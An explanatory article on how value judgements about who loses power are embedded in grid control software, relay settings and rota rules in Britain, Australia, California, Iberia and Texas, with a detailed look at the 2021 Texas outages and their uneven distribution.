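# Value judgements in the automated control of power grids and utilities

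## How do power systems stay balanced, and who makes the decisions?

Electricity, gas and water networks sometimes cannot meet demand, and a person or device then determines which customers go without. On electricity grids, relays and dispatch programs do much of this automatically, following instructions that people wrote months or years earlier. Those instructions contain value judgements about whose loss matters more and how much risk is acceptable, though most of these judgements look like engineering settings.

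Suppose a large power station fails on a cold evening, when customers on a regional network are drawing 1,000 megawatts (MW) and the plants still running can supply only 900. An operator has to cut demand by 100 MW within minutes, which is about what 50,000 to 100,000 homes use at one to two kilowatts each. The operator can do this by switching off feeders, the distribution circuits that each serve a neighbourhood or a group of sites. One feeder runs through a suburb where most houses heat with electricity. Another supplies a glassworks whose furnace will crack if it cools. A third supplies a hospital and several streets of shops and flats, with no switch to separate them from the hospital. Any combination of feeders that adds up to 100 MW would restore the balance, so the operator has to choose which ones to switch off.

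### Balance and frequency

A grid stores very little energy compared with what flows through it, so generators have to put in almost exactly what customers take out, from second to second. Frequency, the number of cycles that alternating current completes each second, indicates whether the two are in balance. It is nominally 60 hertz (Hz) in North America and 50 Hz in Britain and Australia. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), a teaching text from the body responsible for grid reliability in North America, treats each interconnected grid as one large machine with all its generators turning in step. Frequency is the speed of that machine, which rises when there is too much supply and falls when there is too little.

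Grids lose generators daily, and customers seldom notice. When a generator fails, the spinning masses of the others supply the missing energy for a few seconds, but this slows them down, so frequency drops. Governors, which work like the cruise control of a car, detect the drop and raise the output of any machine with spare capacity. Motors in homes and factories also slow down and draw a little less power. In a disturbance on the western North American grid that NERC plots, frequency reached its lowest point about ten seconds after the loss. Governors stop the fall, but a slower layer of control is needed to return frequency to 60 Hz. Over roughly one to ten minutes, software and dispatchers in the control centre raise the output of selected plants.

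In the example, the spare capacity has run out. If nobody acts, frequency keeps falling until the slowing motors have cut demand to match supply. That frequency may be so low that more generators trip, which deepens the shortage and can black out the whole region. Disconnecting 100 MW of demand keeps the other 900 MW supplied. According to *Risk Preparedness Regulations* (2022), an emergency plan from BEIS, then Britain's energy ministry, the British system operator normally keeps frequency within 0.2 Hz of 50 Hz. At 48.8 Hz, relays automatically start disconnecting customers, and they can remove up to 60% of demand if frequency keeps falling.

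### The layers of the grid

Power stations, wind farms and other generators produce electricity. Transmission lines carry it over long distances at high voltage, and distribution networks lower the voltage and deliver it to customers along local lines called feeders. Different organisations often run these layers. A system operator balances the whole grid, while a network company owns the local wires and operates the feeder switches. The system operator's staff may therefore know that a region is 100 MW short but know little about a glassworks on one of its feeders. Staff at the network company who do know about the glassworks act on an order that specifies only how many megawatts to cut.

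Load shedding means deliberately disconnecting some customers so that demand falls to what the system can supply. The wires to their homes still work, but they lose power so that others can keep it. The choice of whom to disconnect therefore needs a justification. Storm damage doesn't need one, because nobody chooses who loses power when a tree brings down a line. The judgement comes afterwards, in deciding the order of repairs.

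### Who decides, and how early

The time available largely determines who can make the choice. The government and regulator in Great Britain have published the following arrangements in some detail.

| Time available | What needs deciding | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Under a second to seconds | Which blocks of customers to cut as frequency falls | Relays, which network companies install and set in advance under the national Grid Code |
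| Minutes | How many megawatts to drop, and where | The system operator orders the amount; network companies switch off blocks from a prepared list |
| Hours | Which groups lose power in turn, and for how long | The system operator draws up the rota; in a prolonged emergency a minister decides its level and duration |
| Hours to weeks | What to repair and reconnect first | The system operator directs the restart of the grid; network companies repair and reconnect |
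| Years | How much spare capacity to pay for | A minister, on the system operator's advice |

Under the procedure BEIS sets out, a manager at the system operator decides how much demand must be cut and by when, and warns the industry about thirty minutes ahead if there is time. The transmission company works out how many stages of reduction this requires and which network companies to instruct. Those companies may first lower the voltage, which reduces demand without cutting anyone off. They then disconnect customers in predetermined blocks, each about 5% of their demand, so nobody in this chain weighs one customer's needs against another's. As Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem (2026), pointed out, the same customers therefore lose power every time these short-notice tools are used. With eight hours' warning, the operator can rotate the cuts instead. For a shortage of days or weeks, the minister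 can take emergency powers.

Loss of load expectation (LOLE) is the expected number of hours a year in which supply will fall short of demand, and the British government has set the standard at three. A shortfall need not cause a blackout, because the operator has other measures to try before disconnecting anyone. The system operator calculates how much capacity would meet the standard, a panel of experts checks its advice, and the minister decides how much to buy.

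The United States divides the work differently. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), a study of what language models might do in control rooms, describes reliability coordinators, who have ultimate authority over the security of the grid, and market operators, who are responsible for affordable supply. About 140 primary and backup transmission control centres handle minute-by-minute operations.

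In either country, the less time there is to act, the earlier someone must have made the choice. A relay that acts within a second carries out a decision that an engineer made long before, probably at a desk with no emergency under way. The absence of a human at the moment of action doesn't make these fast decisions purely technical.

### A dispatch problem in two lines

Dispatch, the choice of which generators and other resources run and at what output, is mostly the work of an optimising program. For one hour of the shortage above, and with the region split into districts A and B of 500 MW each, the problem fits on two lines:

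minimise 60 × *g* + 10,000 × *a* + 10,000 × *b*

subject to *g* + *a* + *b* = 1,000, with *g* no greater than 900

Here *g* is the output of the power stations in megawatts, which costs $60 per megawatt-hour (MWh), and *a* and *b* are the megawatts cut from the two districts. The first line is the objective function, the quantity the program minimizes. The second line gives the constraints, the conditions any answer must meet. Each 10,000 is a penalty weight, which sets how bad one outcome is considered compared with another.

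Without *a* and *b*, the problem has no solution, because 900 cannot equal 1,000. A real program would then return nothing when an answer is most needed. In *Dispatch information*, the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the market in the country's eastern and southern states, calls such a failure unacceptable. It uses penalties so that the program can return the next-best feasible answer.

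With the current weights, the power stations run at 900 MW, the districts lose 100 MW between them, and the total cost is $1,054,000. The total is the same whether A loses all 100 MW, B loses it all, or each loses half, so the choice can depend on something as trivial as the order of the rows in a data file. If B's weight is raised to 10,001, District A loses the whole 100 MW, and will lose it again in every later shortage. This difference of one part in ten thousand has the same effect as a tenfold difference, because a linear program minimizes the total cost, and cutting A costs less in both cases. Anyone who sets the two weights slightly apart to express a mild preference therefore gives one district absolute priority.

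If both weights were set at 50, the program would cut off every customer, because leaving them without power would be cheaper than running the plants. AEMO therefore generally keeps its penalties above the market price cap, the highest price a generator can receive. AEMO's *Schedule of Constraint Violation Penalty Factors* (2024) expresses each penalty as a multiple of that cap, and the cost of breaking a constraint is the multiple times the cap times the number of megawatts involved. Falling short on frequency reserves, the capacity kept ready for the next failure, has a factor between 4 and 10. Network limits that leave a margin for the next failure have a factor of 30 or 35, load shedding has a factor of 150, and limits that protect equipment from damage have a factor of 360. Broadly, then, the program gives up reserves first, then network safety margins, then supply to customers, and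 finally equipment protection. This order avoids a certain, smaller failure now but raises the chance of a large one later.

AEMC, the commission that makes the market's rules, set the price cap at A$23,200 per MWh from July 2026. The program penalises shed load at 150 times the cap, or A$3.48 million per MWh. AEMO wanted the program to give up all five reserve services that guard against a loss of supply, on as many as four generating units, before it shed any load. The factors for those five services add up to 37, and four times 37 is 148, so the factor for shedding load is 150. The penalty is not an estimate of what customers lose, which economists calculate by other means as the value of lost load.

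Even so, the ranking is not strict, because the program adds up penalties. Suppose that relieving an overloaded line by 1 MW means shedding 2 MW of load. The penalty is 300 units for shedding the load and 360 for the overload, so customers lose power. If it takes 3 MW, the penalty for shedding rises to 450, and the solution with the lowest penalty leaves the line overloaded. AEMO reserves the right to change the factors when real-time results are unreasonable, so the decision is not left entirely to the program.

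### Four places for a judgement

A program of this kind can contain value judgements in four places: the quantity it minimises, the weights, the list of exemptions, and the smallest unit that anyone can switch on or off.

The quantity being optimised matters most and attracts the least argument. Cutting one district of 100 MW for three hours leaves 300 MWh of unserved energy, meaning electricity that customers would have used but did not receive. Cutting three such districts for an hour each also leaves 300 MWh. If the objective function contains only unserved energy, the two plans score the same, even though the second shares the burden. If the program instead minimises the number of customers cut, the glassworks goes first, because it counts as one customer but draws as much power as thousands of homes. The Australian program maximises the value of trade. The UK Government's *Electricity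 Supply Emergency Code (ESEC)* (2026), by contrast, aims to distribute supply equally as far as practicable, which a program could do only if it recorded who had already gone without.

Weights do provoke disputes, at least where cross-border trade is involved. In California's market software, scheduling priorities rank exports against local demand (CAISO, 2020). In April 2021 CAISO, the grid operator, proposed changing how it ranks and curtails exports, local load and power passing through the state. Powerex (2021), an electricity trader based in British Columbia, lodged a formal protest with the federal regulator. Households have no such representative to read the schedules. The Australian factors took effect with an operations manager's approval, and AEMO announced changes to a few of them in a short market notice in September 2025. McArdle (2025) reproduced the notice in *Update to Constraint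 Violation Penalty (CVP) Factors* and apologised to readers for how cryptic it might seem. The notice listed no change to the weight on load shedding.

An exemption works like an infinite weight. The exempt site has no variable in the problem, so it keeps its supply unless a shortage overwhelms the whole scheme. The British code calls such places protected sites. They include major hospitals, but also factories where repeated power cuts would do damage worth at least a tenth of the site's fixed assets, and glassmaking is among the eligible industries. The glassworks in the example might therefore keep its supply while the electrically heated suburb lost its own. Exemptions also mean larger cuts for everyone else. If a tenth of the region's 1,000 MW is exempt, the 100 MW cut has to come from the remaining 900 MW, so everyone else loses just over 11% of their power instead of 10%.

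Cables and switchgear determine the smallest group of customers that an operator can disconnect, so it isn't always possible to protect one site alone. Suppose a hospital draws 2 MW from a feeder that carries 12 MW. Keeping the hospital on also keeps on 10 MW of shops and flats, and customers elsewhere lose power instead. The UK Government calls this extra supply "associated load" and tries to keep it small. A site normally qualifies for protection only if it has its own feeder or brings little associated load with it. Otherwise the network company advises it to pay for a new connection or install a standby generator, though the energy ministry can order an exception. Protection therefore depends partly on how engineers laid the cables and on who can afford to change them. The same limit affects people whom everyone would want to protect. A patient on a ventilator at home, supplied by an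 ordinary feeder, loses power with the rest of the street unless the operator keeps the whole feeder on, whatever the weight assigned to that patient's supply in the program.

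## Who is cut off first when supply runs short?

Who is cut off first depends mainly on how much warning there is, because that determines whether relays, control-room orders or rotas are used, and each method selects customers differently. Great Britain publishes rules for all three, and its energy ministry revised the most detailed set, which covers long shortages, in April 2026.

### Automatic relays

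Engineers call the fastest method underfrequency load shedding. A relay in a substation measures the frequency of the local supply and opens a circuit breaker when the reading falls below a fixed value, without any instruction from the control room. National Grid's *The Serviced Grid Code* (2007), an edition of the technical rulebook for the British grid, specified relays that operate in 100 to 150 milliseconds. It also laid down the share of peak demand that each network company's relays had to have shed, in total, by the time frequency fell to each level:

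| Frequency (Hz) | England and Wales, total shed | Southern Scotland, total shed | Northern Scotland, total shed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48.8 | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 48.75 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 48.7 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 48.6 | 27.5% | 0% | 10% |
| 48.5 | 35% | 10% | 10% |
| 48.4 | 42.5% | 20% | 20% |
| 48.2 | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 48.0 | 55% | 40% | 40% |
| 47.8 | 60% | 40% | 40% |

Suppose the region that was 100 MW short is in England and its 1,000 MW of demand is the winter peak. The first two steps remove 50 MW each, so frequency should stop falling near 48.75 Hz, with the other 900 MW still supplied. The later steps are for bigger losses. If the relays removed the whole 60% at 48.8 Hz, the power stations would be producing far more than customers were drawing, and frequency would rise sharply.

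The cuts in the table differ by region. By the time anyone in southern Scotland loses power, at 48.5 Hz, companies in England and Wales have shed 35% of their demand. Each company chooses which of its feeders to put on which step. National Grid ESO's *The Serviced Grid Code* (2023), a later edition with the same totals, requires the company to spread the cuts fairly evenly across its grid supply points, the substations where the national grid feeds the local network. This requirement is geographical and takes no account of who lives along the feeders. The rulebook protects hospitals and other listed sites only from certain cuts that the control room orders, so a relay can still cut them off.

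After frequency recovers, the feeders that the relays disconnected stay off until the system operator orders their reconnection. If reconnection takes too long, the operator can tell companies to disconnect other customers by hand and restore an equal load from the first group. The stated purpose is to make the relays ready again, since a relay can't shed a feeder that is already off, but the swap also spreads the hardship among more customers.

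Rooftop solar panels and other small generators complicate the scheme. If a feeder's customers use 5 MW while their panels produce 3 MW, cutting the feeder relieves the grid of only 2 MW. If the panels produce 6 MW on a bright day, the feeder sends 1 MW to the grid, and cutting it makes the shortage worse. In an independent study for the regulator, *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions*, Bell (2026) questioned whether the present relays could still prevent a collapse on a grid with many such generators and few heavy spinning machines. Bell recommended that, during 2026, the industry update its last review of the relays.

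### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Underfrequency relays are designed for a shortage of generation, but the emergency in Spain and Portugal in April 2025 was of a different kind. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, reconstructs the sequence. At 12:32:57, generators producing 355 MW disconnected in Granada. Another 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz nineteen seconds later, and 928 MW across several provinces one second after that. By 12:33:19, frequency was falling and the peninsula's grid was no longer synchronised with the rest of Europe. Two seconds later, all the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.

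The European Commission's draft *Commission Regulation establishing a network code on electricity emergency and restoration* (2016) requires relays in continental Europe to start shedding load at 49 Hz. The relays did so in both countries, but ENTSO-E found that they could not stop the blackout, because the underlying fault was excessive voltage.

Voltage on a transmission grid depends heavily on reactive power, which flows back and forth without delivering energy. Generators can hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power. When the first plants in Spain disconnected, they stopped absorbing reactive power as well as supplying electricity, so voltage rose and more plants disconnected to avoid damage. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to run as high as 435 kilovolts, which left little room below the level at which generators disconnect. Operators had equipment that could have absorbed more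 reactive power, but they had to switch it on by hand and didn't have time.

Lightly loaded lines also raise voltage. Disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines, so the relays' response to low frequency may have worsened the overvoltage. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, a commentary from a British energy research centre, quotes the panel's finding that the peninsula would have lost synchronism even with much more inertia from spinning mass.

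Spain lost all 25,638 MW of its demand and Portugal all 5,900 MW, and restoration took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Any order of priority was useless by then. Hospitals lost their grid supply along with everyone else, and only those with their own generators or batteries had power. The panel recommended that countries modernise their automatic defences to handle fast voltage changes.

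### Cuts ordered from the control room

When the operator can see a shortage coming a few minutes ahead, it can order cuts before frequency falls far enough to trigger the relays. In Britain, the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which took over from National Grid ESO in 2024, tells each network company to cut the same percentage of its own demand. If the order is for 5%, a company supplying 4,000 MW drops 200 MW. Under National Grid ESO's 2023 text, a company must start disconnecting within two minutes, finish within five, and be able to shed up to 20% without notice.

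Equal percentage cuts are simple to calculate and don't look like favouritism, which matters because the operator's licence forbids it to discriminate unduly between companies or customers. They also suit control room staff, who know little about who uses the power. The rules apply cuts by physical network rather than by supply contract, because an electricity supplier's customers live all over the country and disconnecting 5% of them would do little for a shortage in one area. A household therefore can't improve its position by switching supplier.

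Until October 2023, hospitals had no protection from these fast cuts, and a network company that kept one on could have been in breach of the rulebook. National Grid ESO's *Code Administrator Consultation GC0161* (2023) proposed removing this obstacle. The industry group that reviewed the change examined the ban on undue discrimination closely and concluded that sparing a hospital was "due discrimination", so the ban could stay as it was. The new rule allows companies to protect listed sites but doesn't require them to, because their switches can't always separate a site from the surrounding streets.

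Fast cuts hit the same customers every time, so Britain added a rotating protocol on 13 August 2026. It needs at least eight hours' warning because the companies have to rearrange their networks first. The protocol divides 90% of each company's demand into 18 load blocks, which are groups of feeders carrying about 5% each, and leaves the rest for protected sites. Fourteen of the blocks lose power in alphabetical order for about three hours at a time. The other four, called fast load blocks, are reserved for sudden emergencies.

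Customers in a fast block are exempt from the short-notice rota but are cut off first if a power station fails without warning. Ofgem explained when it approved the protocol that these blocks can be disconnected immediately because this requires no rearrangement of the network. Customers' needs do not affect the order.

Rotation also makes the grid less secure. Companies used to keep the feeders they cut by hand separate from the feeders on the relays. The new blocks cover nearly everyone and don't preserve that separation, so a feeder already off under the rota may be one that a relay was supposed to shed. The more widely a company shares the cuts, the less its relays may have left to shed. The four reserved blocks reduce the danger by giving the operator another 20% to shed before the relays act. NESO's *Final Modification Report GC0176* (2026) leaves the rest of the problem to a later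 review.

The network companies also told the working group that using the protocol could make them miss the reliability targets in their licences, whereas the government's code for long emergencies gave them legal protection. A company could therefore have lost money by using the protocol, even though it was better for customers than the code. Ofgem changed its reporting guidance in April 2026 to grant relief for cuts made under the protocol. The public can read only a summary of the protocol, because NESO considers the full switching instructions a security risk.

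### The rota for a long shortage

If a shortage is likely to last days or weeks, the Electricity Supply Emergency Code applies. It uses the same 18 blocks, but all of them take part. The blocks are lettered A to U, leaving out F, I and O, and customers can find their letter on their electricity bill.

In shortages at the morning or evening peak, the blocks lose power in order, starting at A, for a nominal three hours each. If supply falls 10% short from 15:30 to 21:30 every evening, blocks A and B are off for the first three hours and C and D for the next three. The following evening starts with E and G. A and B are not cut again until the fifth evening, when they have the later slot. The order carries over from one emergency to another, so if K was the last block off in December, L goes first in February. Keeping track of that one letter is enough to stop the same districts from always going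 first.

A different timetable applies when cuts have to continue day and night. At the lowest level, with one block off at a time, nine blocks share the cuts from Monday to Wednesday and the other nine take over from Thursday to Saturday. In the first half of the week, each affected block is cut off two or three times, for a total of six to nine hours. At higher levels, more blocks are off at once. Switching takes time because reconnecting too many customers together would cause a surge in demand. In the worst case, when nine blocks come back as the other nine go off, the changeover can take an hour.

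The Secretary of State, the minister responsible for energy, sets the level of disconnection and how long the rota lasts, on advice from the industry and NESO. NESO turns that into a schedule, and the network companies operate the switches. On a normal day during the emergency, NESO recommends the next day's plan by 14:00 and an emergency team in the energy ministry confirms it by 15:00. The network companies have detailed switching times by 17:30, and the new plan starts at 00:30.

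Under this division, a minister decides how much electricity the country should go without, which is the question that most needs a public answer, but does not choose which streets lose power. A minister who wanted to spare one town would have to interfere openly with a published alphabetical order. The minister can also act faster than before. The UK Government's *Electricity Supply Emergency Code* (2019), the previous edition, required an Order in Council, a formal order under emergency legislation, for a rota and gave companies 48 hours to start. The minister can now use a simpler direction under the Electricity Act in some cases, and companies have 24 hours.

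### Equal blocks and unequal needs

The code is meant to treat blocks equally, with each block's size measured by its demand. Two blocks of equal demand can contain very different numbers of people, since a shopping centre may use as much electricity as several streets of flats. A three-hour cut also affects households differently. A family with a gas stove and thick walls may barely notice it, but it is a serious problem for a neighbour with a newborn baby in a cold, electrically heated house.

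Ignoring these differences has practical advantages. A network company can measure the load on a feeder but knows much less about the households on it, and what it does know goes out of date. People can also argue about need. If companies ranked districts by need, every town would have a reason to lobby for a better place, probably in the middle of the emergency. An alphabetical list leaves nothing to lobby about, and people can plan around it. It is harder to say whether these advantages justify treating different needs the same way. The answer must depend partly on how long the cuts last, since most people can prepare for a three-hour cut.

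Some people can't cope with a power cut, or can cope only with help. British network companies keep a Priority Services Register of customers who need extra support during a cut, including people who rely on medical equipment. National Grid's *Rota Load Disconnections*, a page for customers of its local networks, says that registered households are still included in the rota for disconnection. It advises people who depend on powered medical equipment to speak to their healthcare provider and make a plan.

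The feeder is again the obstacle. Suppose one home in a thousand has a ventilator, and these homes are scattered at random over feeders that each serve a thousand homes. The chance that a given feeder has no ventilator is 0.999 multiplied by itself a thousand times, or about 37%. Exempting every feeder with a ventilator would therefore leave 37% of feeders to take all the cuts. If one home in a hundred had a ventilator, almost no feeders would be left to switch off. A battery in the patient's home is a much cheaper form of protection, but the code doesn't require anyone to provide one. A large residential care home, by contrast, can apply for protected status. Someone who needs the same care may therefore be more likely to keep their power in an institution than at home.

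### Protected sites and their neighbours

The UK Government recognises three grounds for protecting a site from disconnection. The first is that the energy system needs the site. Cutting off a gas compressor station, for example, can deprive power stations of fuel and worsen the shortage, as happened in Texas in February 2021. The second is that disconnection would endanger life or cause serious and prolonged harm to public health, essential services or national security. This covers major hospitals, ambulance control centres, water treatment works, prisons and the data centres that essential services depend on. The third is that disconnection would damage the site's equipment.

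Meeting one of these tests isn't enough. Besides keeping associated load small, most applicants must show that they can't install a standby generator or can't run essential services on one alone. Hospitals and energy sites may be excused from showing this. In return for protection, a site agrees to use only the power its critical work requires during a rota, so a protected hospital should in principle turn off whatever its patients can do without.

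Some customers keep their power only because they share a circuit with a protected site. The 2019 edition used the letter V for both these customers and the protected sites. The 2026 edition lets the acceptable amount of such load vary with the type of site, which presumably means that companies may tolerate more of it for a hospital than for a paper mill. People who live near small generators may also keep their power, whatever the published rota says, if their area is sending a useful amount back to the grid. Nobody thinks these customers deserve better treatment, but separating them would take new cables and switches, which cost money every year, for a national rota that might never be needed.

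The test for equipment damage covers steel, ceramics and paper as well as glass. It compares the cost of repairs or replacements with the value of the site's buildings, machines and other fixed assets, and the threshold is 10%. Damage of £5 million is therefore enough for a site worth £40 million but not for one worth £100 million. The larger site might still qualify under another test in the code, for continuous processes that would take more than 12 hours to restart. Lost wages and spoiled stock don't count towards the 10%, so a restaurant that had to throw out the contents of its freezers would have no claim, however large the loss.

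The test is defensible because a cracked furnace can stop production long after the emergency, and an independent assessor can check the figures. The 2019 edition referred only to "catastrophic damage to high value plant", which left far more to the judgement of whoever read the application. Under the current rule, the ministry can also limit these factories in a severe shortage to the power they need to avoid major damage, so the furnace stays hot while production stops. Even so, the rule protects a factory's machines but not a patient's ventilator at home. Patients usually can't pay for their own feeder and an assessor's report, as a factory can.

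California makes many of the same choices. Its Public Utilities Commission exempts essential customers, including hospitals, police and fire stations, from rotating outages. Pacific Gas and Electric, one of the state's largest utilities, puts exempt circuits in a separate group called Block 50, and ordinary customers on those circuits normally keep their power too. Using medical equipment at home doesn't qualify a customer for an exemption. Unlike Britain, California lets some large businesses avoid rotating outages by agreeing to reduce the load on their entire circuit by up to 15% whenever the outages occur. This gives the grid some relief without blacking out that circuit, but it mostly suits firms that use most of a circuit's power or have a circuit to themselves. In Britain, protected sites must promise to use less, but that promise alone doesn't qualify a site for protection.

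If there isn't enough power even for the sites on Britain's protected list, network companies must use their discretion under the code, giving priority to preserving life and preventing disasters while also meeting the electricity industry's own needs. The minister would have set the level of the cuts and NESO the timetable. But the code doesn't rank hospitals against each other, so the staff of a local network company would have to choose between them.

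## Who lost power in Texas in February 2021, and why?

In February 2021, network companies in Texas planned to rotate power cuts among their customers, but they ran out of feeders they could switch off. Many customers had no power for days, while others never lost it. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), the report of a joint inquiry by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and NERC, reconstructs the emergency almost minute by minute. The inquiry was mainly about the grid, so the evidence on which neighbourhoods lost power comes from satellite images, surveys and a little utility data.

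### The emergency of 15 February

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid for most of the state. The grid has only weak links to the rest of the country and can import little more than 1,000 MW. An Arctic front, widely known as Winter Storm Uri, brought temperatures down to 6°F (−14°C) in Austin and 10°F (−12°C) in Houston. About 55% of homes and businesses in Texas heat with electricity, according to *A Synthesis and Review of Exacerbated Inequities* by Castellanos, Potts and colleagues. Demand reached a winter record of 69,871 MW at 8 p.m. on 14 February.

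Power stations had been failing for days, and after 10 p.m. that evening they failed faster. Across Texas and the neighbouring states that the inquiry covered, freezing caused 44% of the generators' breakdowns and reductions in output, and fuel problems, mostly a shortage of natural gas, caused another 31%. Water froze in the thin pipes that carry pressure readings to a plant's controls, and ice built up on wind turbines. Of the failures due to freezing, 81% happened at temperatures within the plant's own stated design limit. Regulators had recommended better winter protection after a similar cold spell in 2011. In the areas where freezing did most damage, over 40% of plant owners and operators told the inquiry that they had not adopted specific parts of that advice.

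ERCOT declared an emergency at 12:15 a.m. on 15 February, and about an hour later it began ordering network companies to shed load. Its first orders didn't reduce demand fast enough to keep pace with the loss of generation, as more generators were still failing.

| Time | Frequency at the time of the order (Hz) | Total shedding ordered (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 1:20 a.m. | 59.94 | 1,000 |
| 1:45 a.m. | 59.82 | 2,000 |
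| 1:50 a.m. | 59.50 | 5,000 |
| 1:55 a.m. | 59.31 | 8,500 |
| 2:00 a.m. | above 59.6 and rising | 10,500 |

The greatest danger was that generators would disconnect to protect their equipment. Running too slowly can damage a turbine, so ERCOT's rules allow a unit to disconnect once frequency has stayed at or below 59.4 Hz for nine minutes. Frequency fell below that level at 1:51 a.m. and stayed there for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. If it had stayed there for another 4 minutes and 37 seconds, about 17,000 MW of generation would have disconnected, and the whole ERCOT grid might have gone dark.

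The automatic relays helped very little, because their first step was at 59.3 Hz and frequency fell no lower than 59.304 Hz that night. During those minutes, frequency was low enough to keep the generators' timers running but too high to trigger most relays. A few relays operated anyway and shed 276 MW. Otherwise, the grid's survival depended on operators ordering larger cuts by hand.

Generators kept failing through the day, and load shedding reached 20,000 MW by 7 p.m. and lasted nearly three days. The two neighbouring grid operators had better links to the east, where the weather was milder, so they imported nearly 13,000 MW between them. They shed about 3,400 MW at their worst points, for a few hours.

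More than 4.5 million Texas customers lost power, some for four days or longer. FERC and NERC put the death toll at at least 210 and connected most of the deaths to the outages. People died of hypothermia at home and of carbon monoxide poisoning. Castellanos and colleagues cite an official count of 246 and an unofficial estimate of more than 700. The higher figure estimates excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond the normal number for the period, so it can include deaths nobody attributed to the storm. The official count includes road accidents, some of which would have happened without the outages. None of these figures separates people who died after an operator switched off their feeder from those who died after ice brought down a line.

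### Why the cuts stopped rotating

ERCOT divides each shedding order among the network companies in fixed shares. Oncor, which serves Dallas, takes 36%, so it had to shed about 7,200 of the 20,000 MW. The companies choose which feeders to disconnect, but in February 2021 they largely had to spare those with critical customers, such as hospitals, police stations and waterworks, and those on the automatic relays, which had to cover at least 25% of demand.

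Suppose a company normally supplies 1,000 MW, with 250 MW on relay feeders and 300 MW on feeders with a critical customer. That leaves 450 MW to rotate. If the company has to shed 100 MW, each of the remaining feeders is off 22% of the time, or a little over five hours a day. At the worst point in Texas, the order came to about 28% of peak demand. Shedding 280 MW from the same 450 MW keeps each feeder off 62% of the time, or about 15 hours a day. If critical customers are spread over 450 MW of feeders instead of 300 MW, only 300 MW remains to rotate. Each of those feeders is then off 93% of the time, so there is almost no rotation.

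The relay feeders also became a bigger obstacle as the emergency went on, because they stayed on while others went off and so made up a growing share of the remaining demand. At one company, they carried more than 60% of it at times. FERC and NERC suggested that a company in this position could release some relay feeders for rotation and still meet the 25% requirement, but only if it could measure the load on them as conditions changed. ERCOT told companies several times to cut relay feeders by hand to meet their share of the cuts. This weakened the last defence against a collapse, as Britain's rotating blocks also do.

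Austin Energy, the city's own utility, couldn't switch off one group of customers to reconnect another because, its general manager explained, every feeder still on served something critical. Nobody had planned for cuts of this size. In the 2011 cold spell, ERCOT had shed load for less than seven and a half hours, and it didn't hold its load-shedding drills for the winter of 2020 because of the pandemic.

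### Gas facilities missing from the list

Companies switched off some feeders that powered gas wells and processing plants, which reduced the fuel available to gas-fired power stations.

Texas had a procedure that could have prevented this. A gas company could ask its network company to register a site as critical, but most of the production and processing sites in the inquiry's survey had no such status. The Railroad Commission, the state's gas regulator, thought that one reason was the wording of the application form, which excluded "field services", a term that normally includes gas producers. At least one producer had enrolled some of its sites in a programme that allows ERCOT to cut customers' power in an emergency. ERCOT doesn't choose which feeders to disconnect, and it hadn't expected its orders to cut off gas supplies. The wells were missing from the list of critical sites because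 nobody had applied, not because anyone had judged that a gas well mattered less than a police station.

It is uncertain how much this reduced generation. Loss of power caused a little over a fifth of the fall in gas production, but FERC and NERC could not separate the sites that lost power through load shedding from those that lost it through storm damage. The operators' cuts made the gas shortage worse but didn't start it, since 60% of the gas-fired units that ran short of fuel had already failed or reduced their output before the shedding began. Frozen equipment and icy roads reduced gas production more than loss of power did.

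### What the satellite images show

Texas utilities did not have to report which neighbourhoods they had cut off, and most did not disclose the details. Shah (2023), in *The inequitable distribution of power interruptions during the 2021 Texas winter storm*, instead used satellite data that record the state's lights once a night in squares about 450 metres across. Shah compared the average brightness of each populated square over the nights of 15 to 18 February with the previous thirteen months, leaving out cloudy readings and the brightest moonlit nights. Shah also corrected for snow county by county. Before this correction, light reflected by the snow made Texas appear twice as bright during the blackout.

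The comparison gives each square a score:

score = (brightness in the storm − usual brightness) ÷ usual variation

The usual variation is the standard deviation of the square's brightness from night to night. A square that averages 50 units, with a standard deviation of 10, scores −2 if it falls to 30 in the storm. Shah counted squares below −1.6 as dark, because that threshold best matched the county outage totals that a tracking service had gathered from utilities. Shah counted everyone living in a dark square as having lost power, then added up the results for each census block group, an area that usually has fewer than 2,000 residents.

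The method performed fairly well against records that had not been used to set the threshold. Across 51 ZIP codes in Austin, its estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with the utility's counts. In Houston, a company with more than 10,000 voltage sensors had recorded outages in 89% of the areas that the satellite method marked as dark. However, the method missed about 27% of the areas where the sensors had detected an outage.

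A satellite that passes once a night can't measure how long a power cut lasted, and clouds hid a fifth of the squares on all four nights. The method works badly in thinly populated counties, and it can't distinguish a feeder that an operator switched off from one that the storm damaged. Shah found no sign that the errors were larger where more minority or low-income people lived, but that check compared whole counties, and the main results concern much smaller areas.

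Shah sorted the block groups into fifths by the share of residents from racial and ethnic minorities. In mostly white areas, 18% to 19% of people had lost power, compared with 33% in the areas with the largest minority share. Sorting by income showed no clear pattern, with 22% to 24% of people without power in every fifth.

Income mattered only in statistical models that included several factors. In one model that compared areas within the same county, the odds of losing power rose by about 1% for each additional percentage point of minority residents and by 7.8% for each additional $10,000 of median household income. Race made little difference in poor areas but a large one in rich areas. Among the richest areas, the predicted chance of losing power was 30% to 35% in mostly white areas and 70% to 80% in high-minority areas. Only 33% of people in the high-minority fifth lost power overall,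 so predictions that high can apply to fewer than half of them.

The results also depended on how Shah built the models. Being on ERCOT's grid roughly tripled the odds of losing power in one version, but lowered them by about 35% in versions that compared areas within counties. The finding on income therefore deserves less confidence than the gap by race, which is visible without any model.

A critical facility, such as a hospital, fire station or waterworks, lowered a block group's odds of losing power by 16%. A block group with a 25% chance of losing power without such a facility would have had a 22% chance with one.

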